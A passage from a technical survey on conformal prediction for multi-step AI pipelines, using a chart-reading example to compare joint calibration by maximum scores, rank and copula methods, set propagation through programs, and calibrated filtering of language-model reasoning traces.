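In this example with invented numbers, a developer knows the right output of all four steps on nine charts and accepts a joint miss rate of 20%. The label and subtraction scores are one minus the probability of the true output. The location score is one minus the overlap (IoU) between the true box and the detector's box, and the value score is the reading error in units of 10 million.

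| Chart | Label | Location | Value | Subtraction | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
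| 9 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The threshold's rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest maximum, 0.72. All four steps use it. For eight of the nine charts, every step's prediction set then contains the true output.

Calibrating each step separately at 80% would set each threshold at the eighth smallest score in its column, giving 0.72, 0.31, 0.50 and 0.08. The label and location thresholds each exclude chart 8, the value threshold excludes chart 6, and the subtraction threshold excludes chart 3, so only six charts fall within all four.

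For the smudged label from the running example, the shared threshold keeps every string with a probability of at least 0.28, which includes both "2019" (0.58) and "2018" (0.31). But the interval around the bar's estimated height of 41 million is wider, at 33.8 to 48.2 million compared with 36 to 46 million under separate calibration.

### Robot plans and the claim to be first

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) reduced joint coverage of several stages to a maximum score, with a formal theorem, for robot plans. Kotte, who later did the same in PASC, knew of no earlier method. In the 2023 system, KnowNo, a language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. The robot acts if the conformal set contains one action and otherwise asks a person to choose.

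For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues score a calibration plan by the lowest probability that the model gives to the correct action at any step. If a step's nonconformity score is one minus the probability of its correct action, this is equivalent to taking the highest nonconformity score across the steps. They prove that a plan belongs to the calibrated set of plans exactly when each of its actions belongs to the set for its own step. The robot can therefore build the sets one at a time without seeing the later steps. They also prove that the robot completes the chosen share of tasks, provided that people answer its questions correctly.

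The calibration plans assume that the robot acted correctly at every earlier step. In use, this stays true until a prediction set first omits the right action, because a person picks the right action whenever a set has several members. Once a set omits it, the run has already failed, so later steps can't affect the guarantee. A chart pipeline that passes several candidates to its next step has no person to pick the right one.

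Ren and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes. With a target of 75%, the plan was right in 76% of 50 trials and the arm completed the task in 74%. Without help, the model's first choices gave a correct plan in only 41%. The robot asked for help in 92% of the trials and at 58% of the steps, so the success rate depended heavily on the person's help. A baseline that added up the model's uncalibrated probabilities asked for help at 72% of the steps when tuned to the same planning error rate.

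PASC's related-work section cites this paper but wrongly states that it doesn't handle joint coverage of several stages. Taking the maximum score also has a longer history. *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) cites several conformal papers from 2021 to 2023 that used it, and connects it to a correction for multiple hypothesis tests that Westfall and Young published in 1993. *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (2025) describes taking the largest of several scores as "quite straightforward". PASC's contribution is applying the method to chains of separately trained text models.

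KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text describing the scene is accurate, so it doesn't cover perception errors. *Explore until Confident* (2024) uses conformal sets for a vision-language model that answers a question over several time steps while exploring its surroundings. It weights the model's confidence in an answer by the relevance of the current image.

### PASC on a text pipeline

Kotte tests PASC on three stages that extract information from news sentences. The first finds names, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third assigns it one of 18 types, such as person or organisation. The main experiment uses 1,000 sentences for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeats the split five times. The table gives joint coverage, with the average set size in brackets.

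| Target | Separate calibration | Union bound | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% (1.083) | 96.5% (1.083) | 96.4% (1.083) |
| 90% | 86.5% (1.083) | 93.4% (1.083) | 96.4% (1.083) |
| 80% | 65.7% (1.001) | 88.7% (1.083) | 76.6% (1.011) |

Kotte emphasises the middle row, where PASC has the highest coverage at the same set size. A second experiment builds pipelines of up to six stages from the real outputs. With separate calibration, joint coverage falls from about 90% to 53% at six stages, while PASC stays near its target. The 53% is almost exactly 0.9⁶, so the artificial stages must fail nearly independently, which is probably not true of real steps that use the same blurry image.

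### What "covered" means in these results

PASC's theorem is about the score of the true output, but the formulas printed for the three stages score the model's own output. The score for finding names is one minus the probability of the predicted tag at the position where the model is least sure. The linking score is one minus the score of the top-ranked entry, and the typing score is one minus the probability of the best-scoring type.

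With these scores, a sentence counts as covered if the models are confident enough at all three stages, whether or not they are right. In the chart example, a text recogniser that gives "2019" a probability of 0.97 for a label that reads "2018" would score 0.03 and pass easily. The acceptance rule fits this reading, because PASC accepts a new output if its maximum score is at or below the threshold, and a deployed system can check this only for predicted labels, since it doesn't know the true ones. On this reading, the 96.4% is the share of sentences that pass a confidence cut-off and doesn't measure how many accepted outputs are correct.

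If the code uses true labels and only the formulas are wrong, the set sizes are hard to explain. When a sentence goes from missed to covered, at least one of its three sets must gain a member. PASC's coverage lead of 9.9 percentage points over separate calibration should therefore add at least 0.033 to the average set size, unless other sets lose as many members. Yet the average is 1.083 for all three methods. Similarly, PASC's coverage rises from 93.4% with 500 calibration sentences to 96.4% with 1,000, while its average set size falls from 1.122 to 1.083. A single threshold controls both, so they cannot move in opposite directions on the same test sentences.

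PASC's high coverage isn't an advantage over the union bound either, because a method that wastes less than the union bound should come closer to the 90% target, with smaller sets. PASC's theorem caps coverage at 90.1% for 1,000 calibration sentences. The cap requires that no two scores are equal, a condition that Fan and Sesia (2025) state in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* but Kotte's version omits. PASC's coverage is identical at the 95% and 90% targets and doesn't vary across the five splits at either, which suggests that many sentences share the same maximum score and that the threshold is repeatedly set at that score.

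At the 80% target, PASC falls short by 3.4 points, about three times the standard deviation across splits. Kotte's explanation, that a single threshold works best at lower miss rates, can't be right because the theorem holds at every miss rate. One of Kotte's checks suggests that the data are the cause. At a 90% target, coverage for finding names was 86.0% on the original split but averaged 90.2% when Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and reshuffled them. The test sentences are evidently harder than the calibration sentences, which breaks exchangeability.

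The reduction still holds for exchangeable runs scored on their true outputs. Ren and colleagues' robot trials are better evidence that it works in practice, although there were only 50.

### Steps on different scales

A shared threshold works well only if a score of 0.5 is about equally bad at every step. Suppose the developer of the chart pipeline measures reading errors in units of 5 million instead of 10 million, an equally arbitrary choice. The value scores double, and the eighth smallest maximum becomes 1.00. Joint coverage is still at least 80%, and the value interval narrows from ±7.2 million to ±5 million. But the other three sets become useless, because the label step now keeps every string, the locating step keeps every box on the page, and the subtraction step keeps every difference.

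The same happens when one step is worse than the others, because its errors set the threshold for all of them. Timans and colleagues measured the effect on models that predict several numbers at once, with a joint coverage target of 90%. On a small dataset of website traffic with three numbers per example, the raw maximum gave intervals with an average width of 53.8, compared with 46.7 for the union bound. The raw maximum gave narrower intervals than the union bound on two larger datasets. On the one with 16 product prices per example, its average width was 582, compared with 794 for the union bound.

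Using one score also adds labelling work. To compute a maximum, the developer must know the true output of every step on the same chart: the year labels, the boxes, the heights and the difference. Proof-of-Perception, by contrast, can calibrate its text reader on one collection and its chart parser on another. Ren and colleagues spent about four hours labelling 400 examples for plans with several steps, and an hour and a half for single-step tasks.

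### Putting the scores on a common scale

Timans and colleagues propose max-rank, which replaces each score with its rank among the calibration scores for the same step, so the scores' units no longer matter. The developer finds the highest rank in each run, calibrates these ranks as before, and converts the resulting rank back into a separate threshold for each step. On the website traffic data, the average width drops to 32.3, with 91% coverage. Max-rank also gave the smallest intervals of the methods compared for the four coordinates of boxes around objects in driving scenes.

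Timans and colleagues state a coverage guarantee for max-rank, but it can't hold for very small calibration sets. On the nine charts, the method selects rank 9, the highest score in each column. A new score has a 9 in 10 chance of being no higher than the largest of nine calibration scores. If the four steps were independent, all four would pass in only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of runs, below the 80% target. The thresholds come from ranking the calibration runs without the new run, so the method doesn't treat all the runs alike. In simulations, Timans and colleagues found that independent tests need roughly 100 calibration examples each, and correlated tests need fewer. A four-step pipeline might therefore need about 400 runs.

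Learning the scales from separate runs would restore the guarantee, but those runs could not then be used for calibration. Fan and Sesia avoid this split. They start from an ideal procedure that treats all examples alike, standardising each error using the calibration data and the new example's true outcome together. Since that outcome isn't known in advance, they construct slightly more cautious intervals that don't require it. Their method applies when a model predicts several numbers from one input, such as the heights of all the bars in a chart. It would need some adaptation for a pipeline that also returns strings and boxes.

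### Estimating how the steps fail together

A copula is a function that describes how several quantities depend on each other, separately from how each one behaves alone. If $F_j$ is the distribution function of the score at step $j$, then the chance that every score is below its own threshold is

$$
P(s_1 \le q_1, \dots, s_K \le q_K) = C\big(F_1(q_1), \dots, F_K(q_K)\big),
$$

where $C$ is the copula. A developer who knows $C$ can look for the lowest coverage per step that still gives the required joint coverage. For four steps and a joint target of 90%, each needs 97.4% if the scores are independent and only 90% if they always rise and fall together. The thresholds $q_j$ can differ, so a weak reader doesn't loosen the cut-off for the labels.

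Messoudi and colleagues (2021), in *Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, introduced this approach for models with several numerical outputs. They found that simple copulas suffice for some datasets, while others need more flexible ones that take a lot of calibration data to estimate. The guarantee also holds only if the copula is known, according to the review in *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025). Assuming independent draws, Sun and Yu later proved validity for an estimated copula by using one calibration set for the individual scores and another for their dependence.

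*Semiparametric conformal prediction* (Park and Cho, 2025) uses vine copulas, which build the joint distribution of many scores out of pairs and so remain practical with many outputs. It then corrects the estimated threshold to use the data more efficiently. Coverage approaches the target as the calibration set grows, but isn't guaranteed at any particular size. The method can, however, handle calibration examples with missing labels, provided that whether a label is missing doesn't depend on its unseen value. This could matter for multimodal pipelines, since a developer might know the true heights in some charts but not in others.

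### Scoring a whole path

*Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores the chain as a unit, whereas the maximum treats it as a list of separate scores. The method works on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. For example, answering "Where did the director of *Inception* study?" takes two hops, one from the film to Christopher Nolan and one from Nolan to University College London.

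An earlier system called UaG calibrates such searches hop by hop. Lin and colleagues argue that this breaks exchangeability. The first-hop threshold depends on the entire calibration set and affects which entities the second hop can reach, so the second-hop scores of all questions depend on each other. They instead give each question one score. A search retrieves candidate paths, and a small trained network estimates a value for each, lower for more promising paths. A calibration question's score is the lowest value among the retrieved paths that end at a correct answer, or infinity if there are none. For a new question, the system keeps every retrieved path whose value is at or below the calibrated threshold. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, at least one of these paths ends at a correct answer.

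The infinite score accounts for failed searches, while Proof-of-Perception's shortened candidate lists have no such safeguard. But if failures exceed the allowed miss rate, the system keeps everything it retrieved, which may still not include the answer.

Lin and colleagues tested coverage targets from 20% to 70%, far below what one would want for the medical or financial questions they mention as motivation. With a 70% target on WebQSP, a standard question set, their system covered 76.8% with an average of 17.8 answers per question, while UaG covered 72.3% with 98.8. On ComplexWebQuestions, a harder set, UaG missed every target of 50% or more, while Lin and colleagues' system met the 70% target with 24 answers per question, which is still a long list for a user to sort through.

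They also count coverage above the target as a benefit. At a 20% target on WebQSP, the system covers 50.8% of questions, although calibration without ties should give about 20%. With 283 calibration questions, chance can't explain a gap this large. Possible explanations are many tied scores or calibration questions that are harder than the test questions.

A path counts as correct if it ends at a correct answer, regardless of the hops it takes. A path from *Inception* through one of its actors would count as correct if that actor had also studied at University College London. The guarantee therefore covers the answer but not the individual hops, even though the whole path is calibrated.

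## Passing sets of possible values through the program

If ordinary code does the subtraction in the chart question, it always gives the right difference when the heights are right. The methods so far still treat the subtraction as a step that might fail. A designer can instead calibrate only the learned steps (those performed by trained models) and run the rest of the program on their conformal sets. The program then returns a set of possible answers, and the code needs no scores or labels.

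### Running code on ranges

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 to prove facts about programs without trying every possible input. The technique runs code on sets of values by replacing a variable's value with a compact description of all the values the variable might take. In an example from *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a variable that is either 1 or 2 becomes the interval [1, 2].

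Each operation in the program then needs a version that works on descriptions. For subtraction, it is

$$[a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d,\; b - c],$$

because the smallest difference pairs the smallest first number with the largest second number. The new version must be sound, which means that its result includes every value the original operation could produce. It may also include values that can't occur. If a bar is either 30 or 40 million high, the interval from 30 to 40 also admits 35. As *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) explains, the two ends of an interval don't reveal which values between them are reachable, so the analysis has to assume that all of them are.

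### Why the final set contains the answer

*Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) combines conformal prediction with abstract interpretation for programs that mix neural networks with ordinary code. The method represents each network's conformal set as an interval or a similar object, then uses abstract interpretation to carry it through the code.

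Suppose a program has $m$ learned steps with true outputs $z_1^*, \dots, z_m^*$, and the remaining code is a deterministic function $f$ that computes the right answer from them, $y^* = f(z_1^*, \dots, z_m^*)$. Step $j$ returns a conformal set $C_j$ with allowed miss rate $\alpha_j$. Sound propagation returns a set $Y$ that contains $f(z_1, \dots, z_m)$ for every choice of one member $z_j$ from each $C_j$.

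If every $C_j$ contains its true output, the true combination is one of those picks, so $Y$ contains $y^*$. The final set can therefore miss only if at least one learned step misses, and the union bound gives

$$P(y^* \notin Y) \;\le\; \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_m .$$

The number of operations inside $f$ doesn't appear in the bound, so twenty lines of arithmetic use no more of the error budget than one. In the chart question, three learned steps share a budget of 10%, which allows each a miss rate of 3.3% instead of the 2.5% that four steps would get. The sum of the steps' miss rates can overstate the true miss rate for the answer even if steps never fail together, because the answer can still be right when a step misses. If the question is which year had the highest sales, badly misreading a low bar usually doesn't change the answer.

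### A difference between two bars

Take another chart, on which sales were 40 million in 2019 and 48 million in 2021, so the right answer is 8 million. The value step returns the intervals [38, 41] for 2019 and [46, 50] for 2021. The difference then lies in

$$[46 - 41,\; 50 - 38] = [5, 12].$$

Suppose a smudged label leaves a second bar that might be the one for 2019, with a height in [30, 33]. This candidate adds the differences in [46 − 33, 50 − 30] = [13, 20]. The program can keep both intervals or merge them into [5, 20], which adds only the values between 12 and 13. The merged interval still shows that sales rose. It also shows where more effort would help, because identifying the 2019 bar would cut the interval's width from 15 million to 7 million.

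This example relies on running the value step on each candidate bar. The value step is a model that takes another model's output as input, and code for propagating sets through a neural network is rarely available. If the value step had been run only on the top-ranked bar, and that bar was the wrong one, a well-calibrated interval would have surrounded the wrong height. Ramalingam and colleagues instead run the later model on the earlier model's best guess and calibrate it on guesses of the same kind, so its threshold allows for the earlier model's errors. This needs only one call to the later model, but the later model's set has to be wide enough to make up for those errors.

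*TRAQ* (Li et al., 2023) applies the candidate-by-candidate approach to question answering with retrieval, in which a system looks up passages and a language model answers from them. It builds one conformal set of passages and another of answers, then combines them into a single set of answers. TRAQ splits the allowed error rate between the two steps. If it allows 4% for retrieval and 6% for answering, then in at least 90% of cases the first set contains the right passage and the second contains a correct answer based on that passage. An answer counts as correct if it has the right meaning, whatever its wording. TRAQ uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the settings that give the smallest sets, choosing each new setting to try based on the results of earlier ones.

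### Counting people in a photograph

Ramalingam and colleagues illustrate their method with a program that counts the people within 300 pixels of a photograph's left edge. An object detector returns a list of objects, and ordinary code filters the list and counts what remains. The conformal version of the list gives each object a set of possible categories, an interval for each coordinate of its centre, and a flag for whether it definitely exists or only might. In the photograph, two people stand near the left edge, but the detector finds only one. The conformal list contains one definite person and two possible ones in that area, so the count is between 1 and 3.

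The count can also be calibrated directly, by comparing the program's ordinary output with the true count on calibration photographs. If the resulting margin is 1, the detector's count of 1 becomes the interval from 0 to 2. This interval and the earlier one each contain the true count with high probability, and so does their overlap, from 1 to 2. The two calibrations have to split the allowed error rate between them.

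The program can repeat this at intermediate points, wherever it computes something simple such as a number, and pass on only the overlap. This limits the imprecision that builds up during propagation. But the designer must know the whole program in advance and be able to compute the correct value at each of these points for the calibration examples. Proof-of-Perception would usually have to rely on propagation alone, because its planner writes a new program for each question.

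At a branch or loop, the analysis follows every path that the possible values allow. Suppose a loop reads handwritten digits until one exceeds 5, and the first digit lies in [3, 6]. The loop may stop there or continue. If the second digit lies in [8, 9], the final value lies in [3, 9]. Inside the loop, the method calibrates only on examples that reach the same point, because examples that stopped earlier come from a different distribution.

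### Digits and photographs

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ramalingam and colleagues added random specks to about 80% of the images to make the classifier less certain. They then ran ten programs on lists of four to ten images, with 2,000 lists for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The second experiments used photographs from COCO, with 2,476 for calibration and 2,476 for testing, and counted only people and cars. The target was 90% coverage. The table gives the average number of values in the final set for some of the programs.

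| Program | Direct calibration | Propagation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: sum | 16.5 | 31.4 | 16.6 |
| Digits: largest | 7.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| Digits: largest difference between two | 9.0 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| Digits: sum until one exceeds 5 | 81.8 | 99.2 | 49.2 |
| Photographs: number of people and cars | 64.9 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Photographs: people within 100 pixels of a car | 132.4 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
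| Photographs: largest distance between two people, in pixels | 1,139 | 2,587 | 809 |

All three methods met the target, but many of the digit sets are close to useless. For example, the difference between two digits can take only ten values, and propagation alone kept 9.9 of them on average. The sets are this large mainly because of noise in the images. Averaged over the programs, propagation gave sets of 4.2 values on clean images, slightly smaller than those from the other methods, and 14.2 values at the noise level used in the table.

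Propagation does much better at counting objects in photographs. Direct calibration gives every photograph the same margin, so a picture of two people gets the margin that crowded scenes require. Propagated sets stay narrow when the detector has high confidence in its detections. Propagation left 38.5% of photographs undecided on whether they contained at least three people or cars, compared with 88.6% for direct calibration. In the distance program, by contrast, the average propagated set is 2,587 pixels wide. This is more than twice the longest possible distance in a COCO photograph, which measures at most 640 pixels on a side.

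Propagated sets also shrink little when a user accepts more errors by lowering the target coverage. When Ramalingam and colleagues lowered the target on the digit programs from 95% to 70%, directly calibrated sets shrank from 11.5 values to 5.0. Propagated sets shrank only from 14.9 to 12.3, and their coverage stayed at 99%.

Intervals are not the main cause of this waste, since tracking every possible digit separately made the final sets only about 1% smaller on average. It also took nearly six times as long.

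### Why sets grow too wide

Adding two intervals adds their widths, although errors often cancel. Suppose a program totals twelve monthly bars from a chart, each read to within 3 million with 90% coverage. Propagation gives the total a margin of 36 million, or more if the bars must share an error budget. If the reading errors were independent and normally distributed, a margin of about 10 million would be enough for 90% coverage. *Conformalized Interval Arithmetic with Symmetric Calibration* (Luo and Zhou) avoids this excess width by building conformal intervals for the sum or average itself. Division can be worse, because the result is unbounded if the denominator's interval includes zero.

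Propagation also loses links between variables. Suppose the chart program computes 2021's share of the two years' total. It finds that the total lies in [84, 91], then divides [46, 50] by that range to get a share between 50.5% and 59.5%. The lower end uses a 2021 value of 46 in the numerator but 50 in the total, which can't both be right. The actual range is 52.9% to 56.8%, less than half as wide. Rewriting the formula so that each reading appears only once would recover the actual range. Other ways of describing the sets keep some of the links. For example, the octagons mentioned in *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) record constraints on pairs of variables.

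Octagons can't recover a relation between values that the conformal sets never contained. If the chart parser misplaces the bottom of the axis, it may read both bars 2 million too high, but these errors cancel in the difference. Separately calibrated intervals also allow one bar to be too high while the other is too low, and this case determines the ends of [5, 12]. Calibrating the difference directly would account for the cancellation, which is a good reason to calibrate at intermediate points when the program is known.

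### When the logic can be wrong

The coverage proof requires $f$ to be the correct operation. Proof-of-Perception's fusion steps don't meet this requirement because a language model does the subtraction. Even if the model always gave the same output for the same input, the proof would only show that the final set contains the model's answer for the correct heights, and that answer could be wrong. A designer can have the model write code for the subtraction, or treat its reasoning as another learned step with a share of the error budget, as TRAQ does. Asking the model to propagate the intervals itself wouldn't restore the guarantee, because LLMs can fail at this kind of reasoning, as *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* documents.

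The program may also compute something other than what the user asked for. If it subtracts the 2018 value instead of the 2019 value, even perfect propagation yields a set around the wrong answer. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for programs inferred from a user's examples. Its tool, SmartLabel, asks the user questions to eliminate unsuitable candidates, and evaluates the candidates on conformal sets so that a network's mistake doesn't eliminate the right one. SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of the benchmark tasks, with fewer than five rounds of questions on average. Earlier techniques found it in at most 65%.

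### Using rules to remove candidates

Logical rules can also shrink conformal sets. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) studies classifiers that assign several labels at once, and removes every combination of labels that breaks a known rule from the conformal set. On a yearly chart, the rule that each year has one bar would remove any combination in which two bars are labelled 2019. Filtering doesn't reduce coverage if the true labels always obey the rule. But if some charts show planned and actual sales side by side, each year has two bars, and the filter would remove the correct reading.

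*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel et al., 2024) also combines learned predictions with a reasoning component, mainly to preserve coverage when someone tampers with the inputs.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, first released in May 2026) presents COCOCO, a method for models that predict concepts from an input and then infer a label by fixed rules. If the input is two handwritten digits, for example, the concepts are the digits and the label is their sum. COCOCO uses the rules in both directions, from concepts to labels and from labels to concepts. It requires the sets of concepts and labels to agree with each other under the rules (consistency), to contain the truth at a guaranteed rate (coverage), and to be as small as possible (conciseness).

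COCOCO calibrates a set $\Gamma$ of concept combinations and a set $\Upsilon$ of labels separately. If $g$ is the rule that turns concepts into a label, it then revises both sets at once:

$$\Upsilon' = \Upsilon \cap g(\Gamma), \qquad \Gamma' = \Gamma \cap g^{-1}(\Upsilon).$$

The revision keeps each label that some remaining concept combination produces, and each concept combination that produces a remaining label. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a second revision would change nothing and that the result is the largest consistent pair within the original sets.

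The same logic would help with the smudged chart. Suppose direct calibration puts the difference in [3, 11], while the readings allow [5, 12] with the first candidate bar or [13, 20] with the second. The forward revision leaves [5, 11]. The backward revision removes the second bar, since every difference it allows is above 11. Ramalingam and colleagues' method intersects only in the forward direction, so it would narrow the answer but keep the second bar as a candidate.

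The revised sets have a weaker guarantee than the originals. If the rules are correct and complete, revision keeps the true concepts and label whenever the original sets contain them. With miss rates $\beta$ for concepts and $\alpha$ for labels, both original sets contain the true values with probability at least $1 - \alpha - \beta$. Two sets calibrated at 90% coverage therefore guarantee only 80% after revision.

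Bortolotti and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with both sets calibrated at 90%. The table compares the method with forward-only revision on four of these datasets, using the same underlying model, and gives the average number of concept combinations kept.

| Dataset | Size, forward only | Size, COCOCO | Concept coverage, forward only | Concept coverage, COCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
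| Chest X-rays | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91% | 83% |
| Object photographs | 6.3 | 5.9 | 92% | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 | 53.5 | 90% | 83% |
| Digit sums | 100 | 12.1 | 100% | 90% |

The label sets are identical under both methods. COCOCO's concept sets are smaller, but they contain the truth less often, so some of the reduction would disappear at equal coverage. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, yet their conclusion that COCOCO "consistently attains target coverage" is true of the concepts only if the target is 80%. A user who wants 90% could set both miss rates to 5% and accept larger sets.

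In the digit-sum task, the model was trained only on the sums and learned wrong digits that often add up correctly, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. Its digit scores were so poor that the calibrated set contained all 100 pairs. The remaining 12.1 pairs are those that add up to a plausible sum, so the reduction comes entirely from the label set and the rule of addition.

On the object photographs, the rules are incomplete because dogs and horses have the same listed attributes, as do cars and trucks. The guaranteed label coverage falls to 62%, though measured coverage was 89%.

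In another version of COCOCO, the user limits the size of the sets and the method calculates the coverage it can guarantee. With at most two labels and five concept combinations per chest X-ray, label coverage was 91% and concept coverage was 89%, while the guaranteed averages were 82% and 77%. COCOCO still needs explicit rules that a computer can apply in both directions, and listing the possible combinations takes a lot of computation when there are many concepts.

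## Keeping only the part of the reasoning that passes calibration

Propagating sets requires code or rules that a computer can apply, but language models usually write their reasoning in sentences. A correct inference from a wrong premise can still give a wrong conclusion, as in the running example, where the subtraction was correct but used the wrong bar. A designer can therefore let the model write out its reasoning and use calibration to choose a coherent part to return to the user. The guarantee then covers only the returned part, which is free of errors in at least 90% of cases at a 90% target.

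Researchers built these methods mainly for text, but they are easy to follow in a chart-reading example. In the trace below, the model finds the right bars, then misreads one. The risk scores are illustrative, and a higher score means more doubt.

| Step | Claim | Rests on | Risk score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The second bar is 2019 and the fourth is 2021. | the image | 0.10 | yes |
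| 2 | The 2019 bar stands at 31 million. | step 1 | 0.60 | no, it is 40 million |
| 3 | The 2021 bar stands at 55 million. | step 1 | 0.20 | yes |
| 4 | Sales rose by 55 − 31 = 24 million. | steps 2 and 3 | 0.05 | no, because of step 2 |

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced a filter that splits a model's answer into claims and removes those whose estimated risk exceeds a calibrated cut-off. The filter treats each claim separately, so at a cut-off of 0.35 it would delete step 2 but keep step 4. The user would then read that sales rose by 24 million without seeing the incorrect reading that figure is based on.

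### Claims and their premises

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) call an ordered list of claims coherently factual if each claim is deducible from the claims before it, the question, and a body of accepted knowledge. They don't formally define "deducible", because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild, and instead have human annotators judge whether each claim is deducible.

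The deducibility graph is a reasoning graph in which each node is a claim, and a claim's ancestors are all the claims it rests on, directly or through other claims. An ideal graph would also connect every sound claim to the accepted knowledge and leave false claims unconnected, which would make a filter unnecessary. In practice, a language model generates an approximate graph, which shows what each claim rests on but not which claims are false.

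The filter first selects every claim whose risk score is at or below the cut-off, then removes any claim with a missing ancestor. At a cut-off of 0.35, this leaves steps 1 and 3 of the chart trace. Step 4 has the lowest risk score, but the filter removes it because its ancestor, step 2, is missing.

The risk score comes from asking GPT-4 for five alternative answers to the same question. The fewer of those answers contain a claim, the higher its risk score. In a second version, Rubin-Toles and colleagues average a claim's risk with the median risk of the claims derived from it, which lowers the claim's score if those derived claims look safer.

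### One number per trace

To calibrate the filter, annotators check the outputs that different cut-offs would give on each calibration trace. A trace's breaking point is the lowest cut-off that lets an error through. For the chart trace, it is 0.60, where the misread bar first appears in the output. A trace without errors has an infinite breaking point.

With 99 calibration traces and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the filter uses the highest cut-off below the tenth smallest breaking point. A new trace can yield an unsound output only if its breaking point is among the ten lowest of the 100, which has a probability of at most 10% if the traces are exchangeable. As with the maximum score over all steps, each trace contributes a single number, so the steps within it may depend on each other in any way.

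The theorem has a lower and an upper limit:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{output is coherently factual}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower limit requires only exchangeability. It holds even when the graph is poor, because the breaking point depends on whether the actual outputs are sound. The main effect of a poor graph is that the user loses sound claims. The upper limit, which keeps the filter from being too cautious, requires good graphs and assumes that every unfiltered answer contains an error.

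However, the lower limit assumes the annotators' verdicts are correct, and the less laborious way to collect those verdicts relies on the graph. Annotators mark whether each claim would be true if its ancestors were, and a program then computes which sets of claims are sound. If the graph lacks the arrow from step 2 to step 4, the filter could return the 24 million without the reading it came from, and the program could label that output sound. A designer who uses these labels therefore needs good graphs for the lower limit too.

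Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked the first ten graphs from GPT-4o by hand, and all ten met their definition, compared with only four of the first ten from the open model Llama-3.1-70B. But GPT-4o had trouble with long answers containing many claims, which is a concern for long pipelines.

### How much survives

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the filter reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Both limits held when Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated on the cheaper labels and tested against human verdicts on whole outputs. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter fell short of the same targets. But the calibration set had only 50 problems, and with so few, the coverage of a single deployed threshold can fall well below its target. On the word problems in FELM, for which Rubin-Toles and colleagues had only the cheaper labels,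 coverage differed slightly from the target.

An output can be error-free without answering the question, and even an empty output counts as error-free. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer.

The reasoning that remains after filtering can help the model try again. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT the filtered solution and asked it to fill in the gaps. At a 95% target, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. When it started from the older filter's output, which often lacks premises, the rate fell only to 26%.

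The share of claims kept depends heavily on the risk score. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) ran the filter on 202 MATH solutions by GPT-5-mini, which averaged 7.3 claims each. The filter kept an average of 3.33 claims per solution at a 90% target and 1.44 at 95%. Since 81% of the solutions had no errors before filtering, the filter at the 90% target discarded more than half of the claims to raise the share of sound outputs by about nine points.

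In one of their examples, the model solved a problem correctly in 12 claims using Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. This approach is valid but less common, so the alternative answers rarely contained its key steps. Those steps got the worst possible score, and the filter deleted all 12 claims.

Hittesdorf and colleagues instead learn the score from 30 features, such as a claim's position, its connections in the graph, and whether it fits its ancestors. They replace the filter's hard cut-offs with smooth approximations so they can train the scorer directly to keep more true claims. They then use the trained scorer in the original filter, which preserves the guarantee. The filter kept 5.99 claims at the 90% target, with measured coverage of 89.6%, and 2.31 at 95%. A standard classifier trained on the same features to recognise sound claims kept almost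 no claims at strict targets.

### The longest clean opening

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents CROP, a method that doesn't use a graph. CROP reads a finished trace from the beginning and returns every step before the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold $q$. On the chart trace with $q = 0.35$, it returns only step 1, and the remaining steps go to a person or a repair model.

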